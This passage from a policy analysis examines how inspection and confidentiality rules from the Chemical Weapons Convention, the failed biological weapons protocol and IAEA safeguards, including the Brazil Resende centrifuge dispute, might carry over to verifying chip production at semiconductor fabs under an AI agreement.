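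These rules would leave large gaps at a fab. The host has 12 hours' notice before the team lands and up to 12 more before it must start recording traffic, so vehicles can leave unrecorded for up to a day. Even after that, the inspectors have no right to search people or private cars leaving the site. This matters less for chemical weapons, because an incriminating reactor is hard to move and traces of the chemicals can linger, but a box of wafers fits in the boot of a car. An AI agreement would need the gate checks on wafer boxes described earlier to run continuously, because exit monitoring under these rules would start too late.

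The warning time would help a fab much less with hiding machines, because a lithography machine is far too big and delicate to remove overnight.

#### Inside the perimeter

The host and the inspection team negotiate how much the team may see in each place. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to any constitutional protections for property and against searches. It may also protect its national security, but may not use any of these grounds to conceal a violation. The inspectors should begin with the least intrusive methods that will work. They may not collect information that clearly has nothing to do with the suspected violation, and must discard any they collect by accident. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

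No citizen of the accusing or the accused state may serve on the team. In a dispute between the United States and China, that would exclude both countries' engineers. Many of the remaining people who understand advanced fabs come from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which are home to the host's competitors and suppliers. The accusing state may also send an observer, whom the host should normally accept. The host can refuse, but the final report will mention the refusal. The observer sees only as much of the site as the host permits, but the team keeps the observer informed of its findings throughout. A fab that admitted a rival state's observer would therefore have to plan for what the observer could learn from the team.

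The team has 72 hours after returning to its base to submit a preliminary report. Within 20 days of the inspection, the host gets a draft of the final report and can point out confidential material to remove. The final version, due within 30 days, includes the team's judgement of how well the host cooperated and goes to every member state. The Executive Council then considers whether the host broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, the Council can consider making it pay. A similar rule would give a fab some protection against a rival that demanded inspections to learn its secrets or disrupt its work.

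### What the host may cover

The treaty gives a short, open-ended list of protective measures. The host may remove sensitive papers from offices before the inspectors arrive. It may shroud displays, stores and equipment, though inspectors can still see that an object is there and usually how big it is. It may also log off computers and switch off "data indicating devices", such as gauges, so that inspectors can walk through a running plant without reading its temperatures and flow rates.

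Chemical samples need a different kind of protection, because a full analysis could reveal the composition of a company's product. The host may insist that the analysis show only whether a sample contains chemicals listed in the treaty or their breakdown products.

Under random selective access, the host limits how many buildings the inspectors may enter, and the inspectors choose which. The same can apply to the rooms and contents of a building. The inspectors don't see most of the site, but a host that is cheating can't safely leave evidence anywhere because they might pick that spot. For example, UKNA describes inspectors choosing one filing cabinet, or a set of documents that the company may edit before the inspectors read them.

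The last measure on the list is to let only individual inspectors into certain areas. The treaty reserves this for "exceptional cases", presumably because the rest of the team must then rely on one person's account. The British and American guides describe the measure more loosely as limiting the number of inspectors who enter.

BIS recommends some practices that the treaty doesn't list. A company can black out unrelated information in records, plan a route that avoids sensitive areas, or "hide in place", which means leaving an item where it is and not drawing attention to it. These practices disrupt a visit less than covering a roomful of equipment, but inspectors may never learn that their route missed a corridor, whereas they can see a shroud and ask what is under it.

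UKNA tells companies to use protective measures sparingly, since routine use would arouse suspicion and lead to more questions. A fab would find this advice hard to follow because its secrets are spread over most of the production area. An agreement could reduce the suspicion by listing what every fab may always cover, so that inspectors would have reason to worry only when a host covered anything else.

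### The duty to offer another way

A host that restricts access must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the concern by other means and to show that whatever it has covered has no connection with the suspected violation. The treaty suggests partly lifting a shroud, if the host chooses to, or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

Suppose the screen on a fab's lithography machine shows both the number of wafers processed that day and the settings for each exposure. The settings are irrelevant to an AI agreement, so the fab covers the screen, which also hides the wafer count. The fab would then have to give inspectors the count in some other form. An engineer could read the number aloud, but the inspectors would have no reason to believe it. Staff could cover only the settings, or photograph the screen and black out the settings in the picture. The inspectors could also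 count wafers at the machine's loading port for a few hours, then compare their total with the change in the machine's own count. Each method reveals a little more than the last but gives slightly stronger proof, so the two sides could bargain over which to use.

Inspectors can't force their way in, and an honest host might make every reasonable effort and still fail to convince them. In routine inspections, UKNA explains, inspectors may record an "uncertainty" if a company withholds records or doesn't give them enough access to rule out production of Schedule 1 chemicals. This happens very rarely, and it suggests to every member state that the host country is not complying. In Britain, the company may also face prosecution. A company can therefore refuse access, but most of the consequences fall on the government, which has a reason to press the company to cooperate.

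### Who the inspectors are

The OPCW sends each member state the names, nationalities and qualifications of its proposed inspectors. The state has 30 days to reject any of them and doesn't have to give a reason. It can also object to an inspector later, and the objection takes effect after 30 days. But once it has received notice of an inspection, it can't remove anyone from that team, which stops a host from excluding an expert who would understand what it is hiding. If a state's rejections leave too few inspectors, the Director-General can take the matter to the Executive Council.

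A fab would want its government to reject inspectors who had recently worked for competitors or might later work for them. The convention doesn't restrict where inspectors work after they leave, and relies instead on the secrecy obligations in the OPCW annex. Inspectors may never pass confidential information to unauthorised people, even after leaving the job. Each also signs a personal secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. Five years may be too short for chipmaking. TSMC began mass production of 7-nanometre chips in 2018, and SMIC's progress at 7 nanometres was still news eight years later, in 2026.

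Enforcement of confidentiality is weaker than the obligations. Inspectors have diplomatic immunity, which the Director-General may waive after a serious breach. The OPCW accepts no liability for leaks by its staff. A special commission hears confidentiality disputes between a member state and the OPCW, but a company would have to get its government to bring the case. Chipmakers would probably ask for compensation, or for a bond that the inspectorate forfeits if it leaks information, but the convention offers no model for either.

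### What happens to the information

A state or the Director-General can label information about the state's facilities confidential. The OPCW classifies each item, and OPCW's *Section M* (2008), a confidentiality supplement for people who fill in declarations, explains that the level of protection depends on the category. Staff may see confidential material only if they need it for their work, and they should store it, as far as possible, in a form that doesn't directly identify the facility. This could help a chemical company that is one of thousands, but it would do very little for a fab, since anyone who read an anonymous file on advanced AI chip production would have only a few plants to choose from.

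The rules also limit what leaves the site. Inspectors should take away as little confidential information as they can, and may leave plans and photographs locked up at the plant for the next visit. They may not record things they notice by chance that are unrelated to compliance. Where possible they analyse samples on site, and the host can keep a portion of each one. If a sample has to go elsewhere, at least two approved laboratories analyse it. Before leaving, the team gives the host a list of every sample, document and piece of data it is taking. British officials also check that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives. An engineer on the team would still remember what they saw, so a fab would care more about what inspectors see than about what they write down.

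Under the confidentiality annex, the OPCW routinely gives member states the declarations they need to be sure of one another's compliance. States can also ask for a list of Schedule 2 sites, which names the plants and their chemicals but leaves out capacity and the amounts produced. A similar division of information might suit fabs. The inspectorate would see wafer starts and yield, while governments would receive the names of the declared fabs, the total number of chips and a statement that the inspectorate had confirmed the figures. The US or Chinese government might not accept that statement without the underlying numbers.

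### How companies mark their secrets and brief inspectors

American rules make the company responsible for identifying secrets. BIS says that government escorts will not treat information as confidential unless the company has told them that it is. BIS defines confidential business information to include any plant design, process, technology or operating method, as well as quantities and sales. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of confidential business information* (2024) requires companies to point out such information in briefings, facility agreements and inspection reports so that officials can mark it. A fab could do this for its own recipes, but it may not know which details of a supplier's machine are sensitive, and would have to ask the toolmaker well before any inspectors arrived.

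The inspected company gets help from its government. In the United States, a host team of officials will come before the inspection if the company asks, to go over its records and plan the visit. The officials also ask for the company's consent to the inspection and seek a warrant if it refuses. In Britain, the escort is usually two officials and a technical adviser from the government's defence laboratory, for an inspection team of two to four people. A fab would need escorts who could recognise a process secret before an inspector saw it, and few governments employ many such people.

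Every visit starts with a briefing by the company, which may last up to three hours, though UKNA says that one is usually enough. The company describes the site with the help of a map, explains what it declared and how it arrived at the figures, and says which matters are confidential. It should assume that the inspectors know little or nothing about how the plant works, because companies don't declare their manufacturing processes. The company can therefore also use the briefing to suggest how the team could check the declaration. Before inspectors ask for more intrusive access, a fab might propose that they count wafer boxes at one doorway and reconcile the count with test records.

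### Applying the measures to a fab

The measures work best when the secret and the evidence are in different places, as they often are in chemical plants. An inspector can find out whether a plant makes a nerve agent without learning which catalyst it uses to make paint. In a fab, however, the database used to count wafers also records which steps each wafer goes through and in what order. An image detailed enough to confirm that a chip has a usage limiter may also show the circuits around it and how small the fab can make them.

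The applications in this table are inferences from the text of the convention and the way fabs work. The treaty's drafters were not thinking of chips, and no treaty body or chipmaker has proposed these applications.

| Measure | What the fab would cover | What inspectors could still confirm | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing or redacting papers | Recipes, supplier contracts, customers' orders | Wafer and chip totals, from edited records | One production log may hold both the count and the process flow, and inspectors can't easily tell what the fab has blacked out |
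| Shrouding | Recipe screens, labels on materials, the insides of open machines | The number and position of machines, and wafers going in and out | A full cover could hide what type of machine it is, or that it is running undeclared wafers |
| Logging off computers | Machine settings, defect maps, yield charts | Physical counts of wafers and boxes | The wafer-tracking system is the best evidence for the count, so switching it off hides the answer as well |
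| Limiting sample analysis | Everything about a chip except the agreed feature | Whether the identity key or usage limiter is present | Electrical tests can give a yes or no, but imaging a circuit to look for tampering reveals its neighbours |
| Random selective access | Most machines, boxes and records | That the items chosen match the declaration | A fab may have one huge production room, so choosing among buildings means little; inspectors would have to choose boxes or machines |
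| Admitting one inspector | The restricted area, from the rest of the team | A machine count or a spot check | An expert may remember too much, a non-expert may miss the violation, and nobody can back up either of them |
| Planning the route | Areas that inspectors never pass | What happens along the route | Inspectors can't rule out undeclared machines in places they don't visit |
| Offering another way | Whatever the fab has refused to show | Depends on the offer: a partly lifted cover, a view from the doorway, a count at the loading port | A glance can show that a machine exists, but a count needs figures over weeks or months |

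## What chemical inspections and trial visits have shown

The OPCW has inspected chemical companies thousands of times under the routine rules. It has carried out challenge inspections only as exercises, so the evidence about them comes mostly from trial runs, many held before the convention existed.

### Routine inspections in practice

OPCW (2025) reports 200 industry inspections in 2024. Inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" about compliance, but 11 inspections left an issue that needed further attention. Problems with declarations were far more common. Inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration after 108 inspections, and declaration errors led to three inspections of plants that the rules didn't cover.

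The OPCW completed its 3,000th industry inspection in August 2015, according to OPCW (2015). Adding the annual figures since then gives roughly 4,800 by the end of 2024. Inspectors made 241 visits a year until 2019 and only about 80 a year during the pandemic, and they have not returned to the earlier pace. China hosted its 500th industry inspection in 2024, according to the yearbook of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. If China refused on principle to let international inspectors into its factories under an AI agreement, it would be departing from its own practice.

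Most plants see inspectors very rarely. The last column below assumes that inspectors keep up the 2024 rate and spread their visits evenly.

| Type of site | Sites open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Average gap between visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

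Most of these plants are inspected only once in a generation, which gives a spy on the inspection team one chance to learn their secrets. A fab under a production cap would need checks all year round, so a good record of protecting secrets at chemical plants is only weak evidence that a fab's secrets would be safe.

Inspectors rarely take samples. According to the OPCW, they did so in 55 of the 1,923 industry inspections between 2015 and 2024, or about 3%. In the rest, they relied on observation, conversations with staff and records. The rules limiting what a laboratory may look for in a sample have therefore had little use in industry, although they are among those that fab operators would most want to adopt for testing chips.

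When one country exports a listed chemical to another, both governments declare the amount. For 2023 they declared 807 transfers above the reporting threshold, and 567 of these (70%) showed discrepancies. Most are presumably honest mistakes or differences in how governments keep records. Chips have serial numbers, which should make matching easier, but unfinished chips also cross borders for packaging, and inspectors comparing a fab's shipments with a packaging plant's receipts should expect many innocent mismatches. They would need a way to resolve these without demanding the fab's full production log each time.

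No company is publicly known to have lost a trade secret through an OPCW inspection, but companies have little reason to publicise such a loss and may never trace one to its source. In the best-known breach of the OPCW's confidentiality rules, an internal engineering assessment of an alleged chemical attack at Douma, in Syria, became public in 2019. Investigators appointed by the OPCW concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors, who believed that the organisation had misrepresented the evidence, had broken their confidentiality obligations. Secrecy agreements didn't stop these inspectors, and they might not stop someone who stood to make money from a disclosure.

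### Challenge inspections remain untested

By July 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, no state had requested a challenge inspection, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments have preferred improvised arrangements, under which the OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Ukraine, Malaysia and elsewhere. In March 2026, France joined in a formal request for clarification, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). Such requests fall under the same article of the treaty as challenge inspections but do not demand an inspection.

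Nobody knows whether a host would keep to the treaty's deadlines with its reputation at stake, or how a team would settle an argument about a covered machine with a government that wanted it to leave. The team might also have trouble entering the country. Of the convention's 193 member states, 51 had not told the OPCW where inspection teams may enter, and 20 had given no usable information about visas for inspectors. An AI agreement would involve far fewer host countries and could require them to provide this information before it took effect.

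Syria is the closest the OPCW has come to inspecting an unwilling host. A special decision of its Executive Council entitled inspectors to enter every room of every building at two Syrian research sites, much more than managed access allows. In November 2018 they found a Schedule 2 chemical at one of the sites, Barzah. Eight rounds of inspections later, in November 2024, they still had no explanation that would let them close the matter. They depended on Syria for that explanation because laboratory analysis could establish only that the chemical had been there.

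Inspectors at a fab could easily end up in the same position. If they found 200 more wafers than the fab had declared, they would depend on the fab to explain the difference, even with unlimited access to the building. An agreement would need to specify what happens if the fab never explains it.

### What happened in the trial inspections

In the years before the convention opened for signature, governments tested the proposed rules at their own sites. Britain ran four such trials at military sites, using random selective access. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that Britain concluded inspectors could do their job even at the most sensitive sites, such as nuclear weapons stores, while the host kept its secrets.

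The government that reached this conclusion had proposed the method and owned the sites, so its conclusion carries somewhat less weight. The sites were also easier cases because a host can cover a nuclear bomb without covering anything relevant to a search for chemical shells. The trials are good evidence that a fab could hide its recipes from someone checking for undeclared machines. They don't help much with wafer counts, because the inspector would need the same information the fab wants to keep secret.

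East Germany proposed a different method, in which inspections become more intrusive in stages and inspectors move to the next stage only if doubts remain. The United States tried this in two of its own exercises. It would suit a fab quite well, because inspectors could begin with records and finished chips and enter the clean room only if those left doubts. But the host knows what the early stages involve and can prepare for them.

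Greco adds that several of the trial reports stressed cooperation between inspectors and hosts as the key to settling disputes over confidentiality. Greco therefore favours choosing sites at random, because a random visit does not imply that the host is under suspicion. There are so few advanced fabs that every one would be inspected regularly instead of being picked at random. Inspectors could still choose the date and the batch of wafers at random, which would give some of the same benefit.

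*The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, describes an inspection exercise at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, that included a test of espionage. The inspection team included a Monsanto chemical engineer who was unfamiliar with the plant and whose task was to collect as much useful commercial information as possible. By looking around and auditing the plant's records, the engineer deduced enough about the production process to save a competitor significant time and money.

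According to the study, this may be a worst case, because the engineer had two and a half days to spy, had no regular inspection work, and was supervised less closely than the rest of the team. But the engineer made only one visit, and an inspector who returned to the same fab every month could make up for closer supervision by gathering information gradually. The result also depended on records, the evidence inspectors need most for a count.

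### The 1993 study's findings on trade secrets

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, found that American chemical companies supported the treaty and that their main worry about inspections was losing trade secrets. It described several ways this could happen. Container labels might identify suppliers and the purity of raw materials, and gauges might show a reaction's temperature and pressure. Residue from a valve could reveal other products made with the same equipment. A trained engineer could work out flow rates from a piping diagram and a view of the plant.

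A study commissioned by the Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade group, suggested that an engineer could reconstruct a company's technology from pieces of data that didn't deserve protection individually. This would be a serious problem in a fab, where an inspector might infer a good deal about the process flow from a list of machines, a delivery schedule for gases and a rough idea of how long each wafer spends inside. The host would have to consider what an inspector could learn from everything seen so far, rather than judge each item separately.

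The study still concluded that inspections would probably increase the danger of industrial espionage only marginally, because spies had easier methods. To use an inspection, a foreign company would need to have its person assigned to the right team and sent to the right plant, knowing what to look for. It would be simpler to bribe an employee. The study cites a survey in which eight of 11 chemical companies reported attempts to steal their secrets, and in which current or former employees were involved in 37% of the chemical industry's incidents. (These are shaky numbers. Only 246 of the 5,000 companies approached for the full survey replied, and victims may have been likelier to answer.)

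This is probably the best argument for admitting inspectors to a fab, but it applies less well there than to chemical plants. There are thousands of chemical plants, so a spy could not count on being sent to a particular one. An inspector of advanced AI chip fabs would always be sent to one of the few plants worth spying on.

The study also said that plant officials should not have to open their most sensitive files, including production yields, temperatures, reaction times and customer lists. Yet inspectors were still expected to draw up a mass balance, which gives at least a rough idea of the yield. Chemical companies could tolerate this contradiction because a rough balance was good enough. It would cause trouble for a chip count, because a fab could hide a few thousand chips within the margin of error of a rough yield, so inspectors would press for the exact figure.

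The study suggested that companies could keep separate records for chemicals covered by the treaty, so that an audit of those wouldn't expose the rest of the business. A fab could do the same for AI chips. But the study noted that inspectors might still insist on seeing all the records to check that nothing was missing from the separate set. A fab that makes phone chips on the same machines as AI chips should expect the same demand.

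Later American guidance for companies, including the handbook described earlier, seems to put the 1993 study's advice into practical form, and the government now offers the advance help that the study recommended. The main difference is that the study treated the loss of secrets as the central danger, while much of the guidance covers records, site boundaries and other practical preparation. The 2024 inspection results suggest that companies most often need help with this preparation.

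The study feared that inspectors recruited from industry would be tempted to spy for the companies they hoped to return to. It suggested permanent careers to reduce the temptation, and reported that some analysts wanted to ban inspectors from private industry for at least five years after they left. The OPCW instead normally limits inspectors to seven years of service. It complains that this makes it hard to keep the necessary skills, and since November 2024 it has been able to rehire former inspectors. For a fab, the loss of skill would be a smaller problem than the risk of leaked secrets. A seven-year limit would regularly put people who know the inside of every leading fab on the job market, and the fabs' competitors would be their most obvious employers.

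### The biological weapons protocol

Negotiators failed to set up a similar system for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans such weapons but has no inspectors. From 1995 to 2001 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added them. Governments would have declared certain sites, including some vaccine and biotechnology plants. A new organisation would have visited these sites at random and investigated suspected violations.

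Several governments, including those of Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and Brazil, held trial visits at vaccine, drug and other biological plants during the 1990s. They generally reported that a host could satisfy the visitors without giving away commercial secrets. But as in the chemical trials, the hosts were volunteers and the visitors were friendly.

The American drug industry was not persuaded, and its main lobby group, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, opposed routine visits, though it could accept an investigation where there was serious evidence of a violation. Drug companies depend on microbes and cells that they have spent years improving, and on growth conditions that they often keep secret instead of patenting. A thief can grow more cells from a few, so a swab from the wrong surface might be enough to steal a plant's most valuable asset. Companies also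 feared that news of a bioweapons visit would by itself damage their reputation.

In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other governments that the United States could not support the draft, and without American support the talks collapsed. The Bush administration argued that the draft would endanger confidential business information and national security but do little to catch or deter cheats, since a bioweapons programme can be small and use the same equipment as legitimate work.

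Trade secrets were only one of the reasons. The administration also wanted to protect American biodefence research and was sceptical of several other treaties at the time, so it is hard to say whether a protocol that fully satisfied the drug companies would have survived.

Defenders of the protocol, such as Graham Pearson, a former head of Britain's chemical and biological defence laboratory at Porton Down, thought the objections were badly exaggerated. In a routine visit, the host would have decided how much access to give. Chemical companies were already subject to more demanding inspections under the chemical convention, and drug companies were used to visits from regulators, some of them foreign. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that British drug inspectors periodically visited American plants that made certain sterile medicines for sale in Britain, and needed the company's permission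 before releasing any information.

The comparison with drug regulators only partly supports the defenders' case, because a company that admits a British regulator can sell its medicine in Britain but would have gained nothing by admitting a weapons inspector. An AI agreement could give companies more reason to admit inspectors if, as in the draft discussed earlier, only monitored fabs could make AI chips.

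The two American criticisms were also hard to address together, because each limit on access that reassured the companies made it easier to argue that visits would catch nobody. Defenders could answer that visits were only one part of a system that also included declarations and investigations, but companies saw the individual visits, and critics attacked them. Anyone drafting rules for fabs could face the same problem if they limit access until inspections no longer seem worth the remaining risk.

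The chemical negotiators had consulted industry better. Greco describes regular meetings between diplomats and industry representatives in Geneva, and a joint set of proposals that the main chemical associations submitted in June 1991. Those companies could insist on specific protections while the text was still being negotiated. Chipmakers, toolmakers and chip designers would probably have to be involved just as early, if only because most diplomats wouldn't know which details of a fab were dangerous to reveal.

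### When the inspectorate is the weak point

Inspections can endanger secrets even if every inspector behaves well, because governments may use them as cover for spying. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for banned weapons. Its staff were largely on loan from governments. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to spy on the Iraqi military. According to the Washington Post, American technicians had hidden listening equipment in the relay stations that carried pictures from the UN's monitoring cameras, and had not told UNSCOM.

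Later that year the UN replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. That reduced the problem of divided loyalty among the staff, but it did not address the risk of listening equipment in the hardware, where UNSCOM's had been. Replacing foreign engineers in a fab with cameras or meters would not remove the risk of spying if one government built and maintained the instruments. The host would want to take them apart, or at least a few chosen at random from the same batch.

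Outsiders may also attack an honest inspectorate. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a hotel car park beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. The boot of their car held equipment for breaking into the organisation's wireless network. The OPCW was then investigating the Douma attack and the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England. The Dutch expelled the four men and made the case public in October, and Russia denied wrongdoing.

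The officers were presumably seeking information about those investigations rather than commercial secrets such as paint recipes. An office that held wafer starts and yields for every advanced fab in the world would be a more valuable target than any one of those fabs, and it would have to defend itself against the intelligence services of its own members. The safest course is to keep as little as possible at headquarters. A second American trial inspection offers a modest precedent. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the company stored sensitive drawings in a locked container at the plant, and the inspectors left without them.

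A member state can also weaken an inspectorate by not paying for it. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full share. The director-general told staff that operational activities would pause in December. The consequences would be worse under an AI agreement that bans production wherever monitoring has lapsed. A large member could shut down other countries' fabs by withholding its dues, or the council could let the fabs run unmonitored. Fees on each chip produced would be more dependable, but they would give the inspectorate an interest in high production.

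### Is a fab more like a chemical plant or a drug plant?

Chemical inspectors can test for a nerve agent and ignore everything else in the sample, because the agent is a particular molecule. At a drug plant, though, the same organism, tank and growth medium might be used to make a vaccine or a weapon, so inspectors may have to examine what the company wants to hide.

For checking features, a fab looks more like the chemical plant, because inspectors can test finished chips away from the production line. A chip is also safer to hand over than a microbe because it can't be used to grow more, although taking it apart would reveal something about the design and the process.

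Counting chips is more like inspecting the drug plant. If the agreement allows 36,000 chips, the 36,001st is physically identical to the legal ones, so laboratory tests could not detect the violation and inspectors would again need the production records. However, the fab's process is very hard to steal because it depends on hundreds of steps and on machines that few companies can buy, whereas a drug company's strain fits in a test tube. An inspector's observations would be most useful to a rival chipmaker, which would probably already have similar machines and be stuck on only a few steps.

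A fab might be easier to inspect than many chemical plants if inspectors could count wafers reliably without reading the production log. If they needed the log, the fab's owner would object much as the drug companies did, and the U.S. government might be just as receptive.

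## Nuclear enrichment plants and missile factories inspected without revealing designs

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem decades ago. Operators of uranium enrichment plants keep the design of their machines secret, but other countries want to know what the plants produce. Late in the Cold War, American and Soviet inspectors also began checking the missiles that left each other's factories, without going inside. In both cases, inspectors mostly examined the product rather than the process, as a fab's owner would prefer.

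### Measuring what enters and leaves an enrichment plant

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, while bombs typically use about 90%. A centrifuge plant spins uranium gas very fast, which separates the slightly lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Each centrifuge raises the concentration only a little, so the plant pipes many together into groups called cascades.

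The secret is the design of the centrifuge, which is valuable to competitors and to anyone who wants a bomb. Inspectors need to find out how much uranium the plant enriches and how far, and they can learn most of this without knowing how the machines work. Uranium enters as feed and leaves either as enriched product or as depleted leftovers, called tails. Let F, P and T be the amounts of uranium in the feed, product and tails, and f, p and t the share of uranium-235 in each. Then two equations must hold:

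F = P + T

f × F = p × P + t × T

Together they give the amount of product: P = F × (f − t) / (p − t). Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium containing 0.71% uranium-235, and samples show 4% in the product and 0.3% in the tails. The plant must have made about 11.1 tonnes of product. If it can show inspectors only 10 tonnes, about 1.1 tonnes are missing.

Only the first equation applies to a fab. Every die that goes in has to come out as a working chip or as scrap, but no measurement like the uranium-235 share determines how many should be in each group. Inspecting the scrap could partly make up for this. Enrichment plants store their tails in cylinders that inspectors can sample, and a fab could likewise keep its scrapped dies until inspectors had tested a random selection. If many of them worked, the fab would have been understating its yield.

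The uranium measurements can miss a plant that processes undeclared uranium or feeds its product back through the cascades until it is enriched enough for a bomb. Inspectors might find the extra pipe connections this would require, but only by entering the centrifuge hall.

### The Hexapartite arrangement

According to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), governments disagreed for more than a decade about inspectors' access to centrifuge halls. The project itself was a set of talks in the early 1980s among the holders of centrifuge technology and the inspectorates, and it finally produced a model approach. Inspectors would measure the uranium entering and leaving the plant and make a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls along agreed routes.

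The negotiators compared several degrees of access before settling on this approach. American experts, for example, prepared a range of options for a plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. Several countries, including two with nuclear weapons, then promised to use the approach at their current and future plants, although the participants never fully agreed on what the inspections should achieve. Negotiators planning fab inspections might also find it easier to agree on a counting point and a walking route than on how large a violation the inspections must be able to detect.

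Much of the difficulty was between allies. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands ran a joint enrichment programme, so a concession at one country's plant could affect all three. Walker found that by late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the IAEA over the plant at Almelo, against British and West German positions. A government that negotiated access to a fab could create a similar problem for its partners, because the machines inside would contain the secrets of toolmakers in other countries.

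Inspectors visiting the centrifuge hall can compare the pipework with the declared design and look for places where someone could add or remove uranium. They can also measure radiation through the pipe walls to check how enriched the gas is. They see the outsides of the centrifuges and roughly how many there are, but the working parts stay inside their casings.

The remaining doubts are about what happens between visits. *Brazil as Litmus Test* (Squassoni and Fite, 2005) reported that some people doubted whether safeguards (the IAEA's term for its inspections and accounting) could rule out undeclared activity at centrifuge plants. By then the IAEA had 20 years' experience with such plants and was considering an update to the Hexapartite approach. Introducing new methods and technologies at the European plants had not gone smoothly.

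In a fab, unannounced visits would work best as a check on the counting system. Inspectors could follow the wafers' path from the machines to the counting point and look for a door or loading port missing from the plans. They wouldn't need to read any screens. They would find it harder to tell what the machines had made the day before, because a fab can switch from phone chips to AI chips by changing masks and recipes, without moving pipes or walls.

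### The IAEA's managed-access clause

The IAEA's rule on managed access is Article 7 of the Additional Protocol, an agreement states can sign to give inspectors wider access than ordinary safeguards do. A state can ask for managed access to keep information from people who might use it to build nuclear weapons, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercially sensitive information. It can tell the IAEA in advance where it may want managed access. The arrangements must not stop the IAEA from doing what is necessary to give credible assurance that a place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

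The preamble to the UK's protocol with the IAEA adds that the agency must take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets (UK government, 2024). It also limits the frequency and intensity of the agency's work to the minimum consistent with effective and efficient safeguards.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists measures for protecting secrets during inspections, such as shrouding equipment and logging off computers. Article 7 of the IAEA's Model Additional Protocol leaves the measures to negotiation. It gives only the permitted reasons for restricting access and a limit, which is that restrictions must not prevent the inspections needed to give credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear material. A similar limit would be useful in an AI agreement because both sides could use it to judge any proposed restriction. For example, a fab could hide its gas flows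 but not its wafer count.

Giving each fab the right to name sensitive places in advance would also help. This would work like the list of permitted covers suggested earlier, except that each fab could draw up its own list, and inspectors could object to it before an inspection began.

### Brazil's covered centrifuges

The best-known dispute over hiding equipment from the IAEA took place at Resende, Brazil, where a state-owned company was preparing in 2004 to open an enrichment plant with centrifuges designed by the Brazilian navy. Brazil had not signed an Additional Protocol, so Brazil and the IAEA had to settle the dispute under older rules.

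The IAEA wanted full visual access to the centrifuge hall to make sure nobody could divert uranium to a weapons programme. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites* reports that inspectors who visited early that year found parts of the plant and its equipment concealed. In April, the Association reported, Brazil restricted them to the area around the plant and to monitoring uranium as it arrived and left. Brazil maintained that this should be enough. It was offering the measurements in the Hexapartite approach without proper access to the hall.

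Brazil said it had a commercial secret to protect. Its centrifuges used two magnetic bearings where others used one, according to Squassoni and Fite, and it reportedly worried that two hours' notice of a visit would be too short to cover them. EBC's *Brazil is open to inspection of nuclear facilities* (2004) reported that the science minister, Eduardo Campos, promised to help the IAEA inspect but also to "protect our technology, as all countries in the world do".

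In October the IAEA accepted some restrictions for a trial visit. Three inspectors went to the plant to test whether they could do their job under these restrictions, according to Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004). They could see pipes and valves, but panels hid other parts of the centrifuges. Inspectors returned on 16 November to confirm what Brazil had told them about the next steps towards enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005).

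The two sides reached a compromise by the end of the month. As Squassoni and Fite understood it, Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the first section of the plant but had to redesign the casings for later sections. The IAEA would add surveillance and other safeguards at the points where gas entered and left the cascades. MercoPress' *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection* (2004) reported that the plant would first enrich small amounts for six to eight months while the authorities made final adjustments. According to Morrison's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*, the plant formally opened in May 2006.

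The inspectors therefore learned how the pipes connected the machines, which matters for judging whether a plant could make bomb material, without seeing the bearings. IAEA officials were reportedly confident that this was enough, but some outsiders were not.

Milhollin and Palmer (2004), in *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, suspected that the panels hid the design's origin. The article, also published by the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks weapons proliferation, cited evidence that Karl-Heinz Schaab and other experts had helped Brazil. Schaab had worked for a German firm that developed centrifuges for the European enrichment company Urenco. Brazil's science minister said the technology was entirely Brazilian. The secrecy made the dispute hard to settle, and Squassoni and Fite pointed out that outsiders also couldn't tell how efficient the centrifuges were.

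A Chinese fab might have similar reasons for covering a machine. If it had obtained foreign equipment in breach of export controls, it would want to hide the nameplates from any inspector who might tell the US government. An AI agreement could allow this, because a machine's origin doesn't affect how many wafers it processes. But inspectors would have to accept that a cover might hide wrongdoing outside the agreement, which would be much harder for American inspectors than for staff of an international body.

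Milhollin and Palmer also worried about unaccounted-for uranium. Every enrichment plant has some, and they expected Resende to have much more than Brazil's small pilot plant. A large fab would have the same problem. If it processes a million AI dies a year, a 1% uncertainty is 10,000 dies, the number of chips Baker assumes a serious violation would need.

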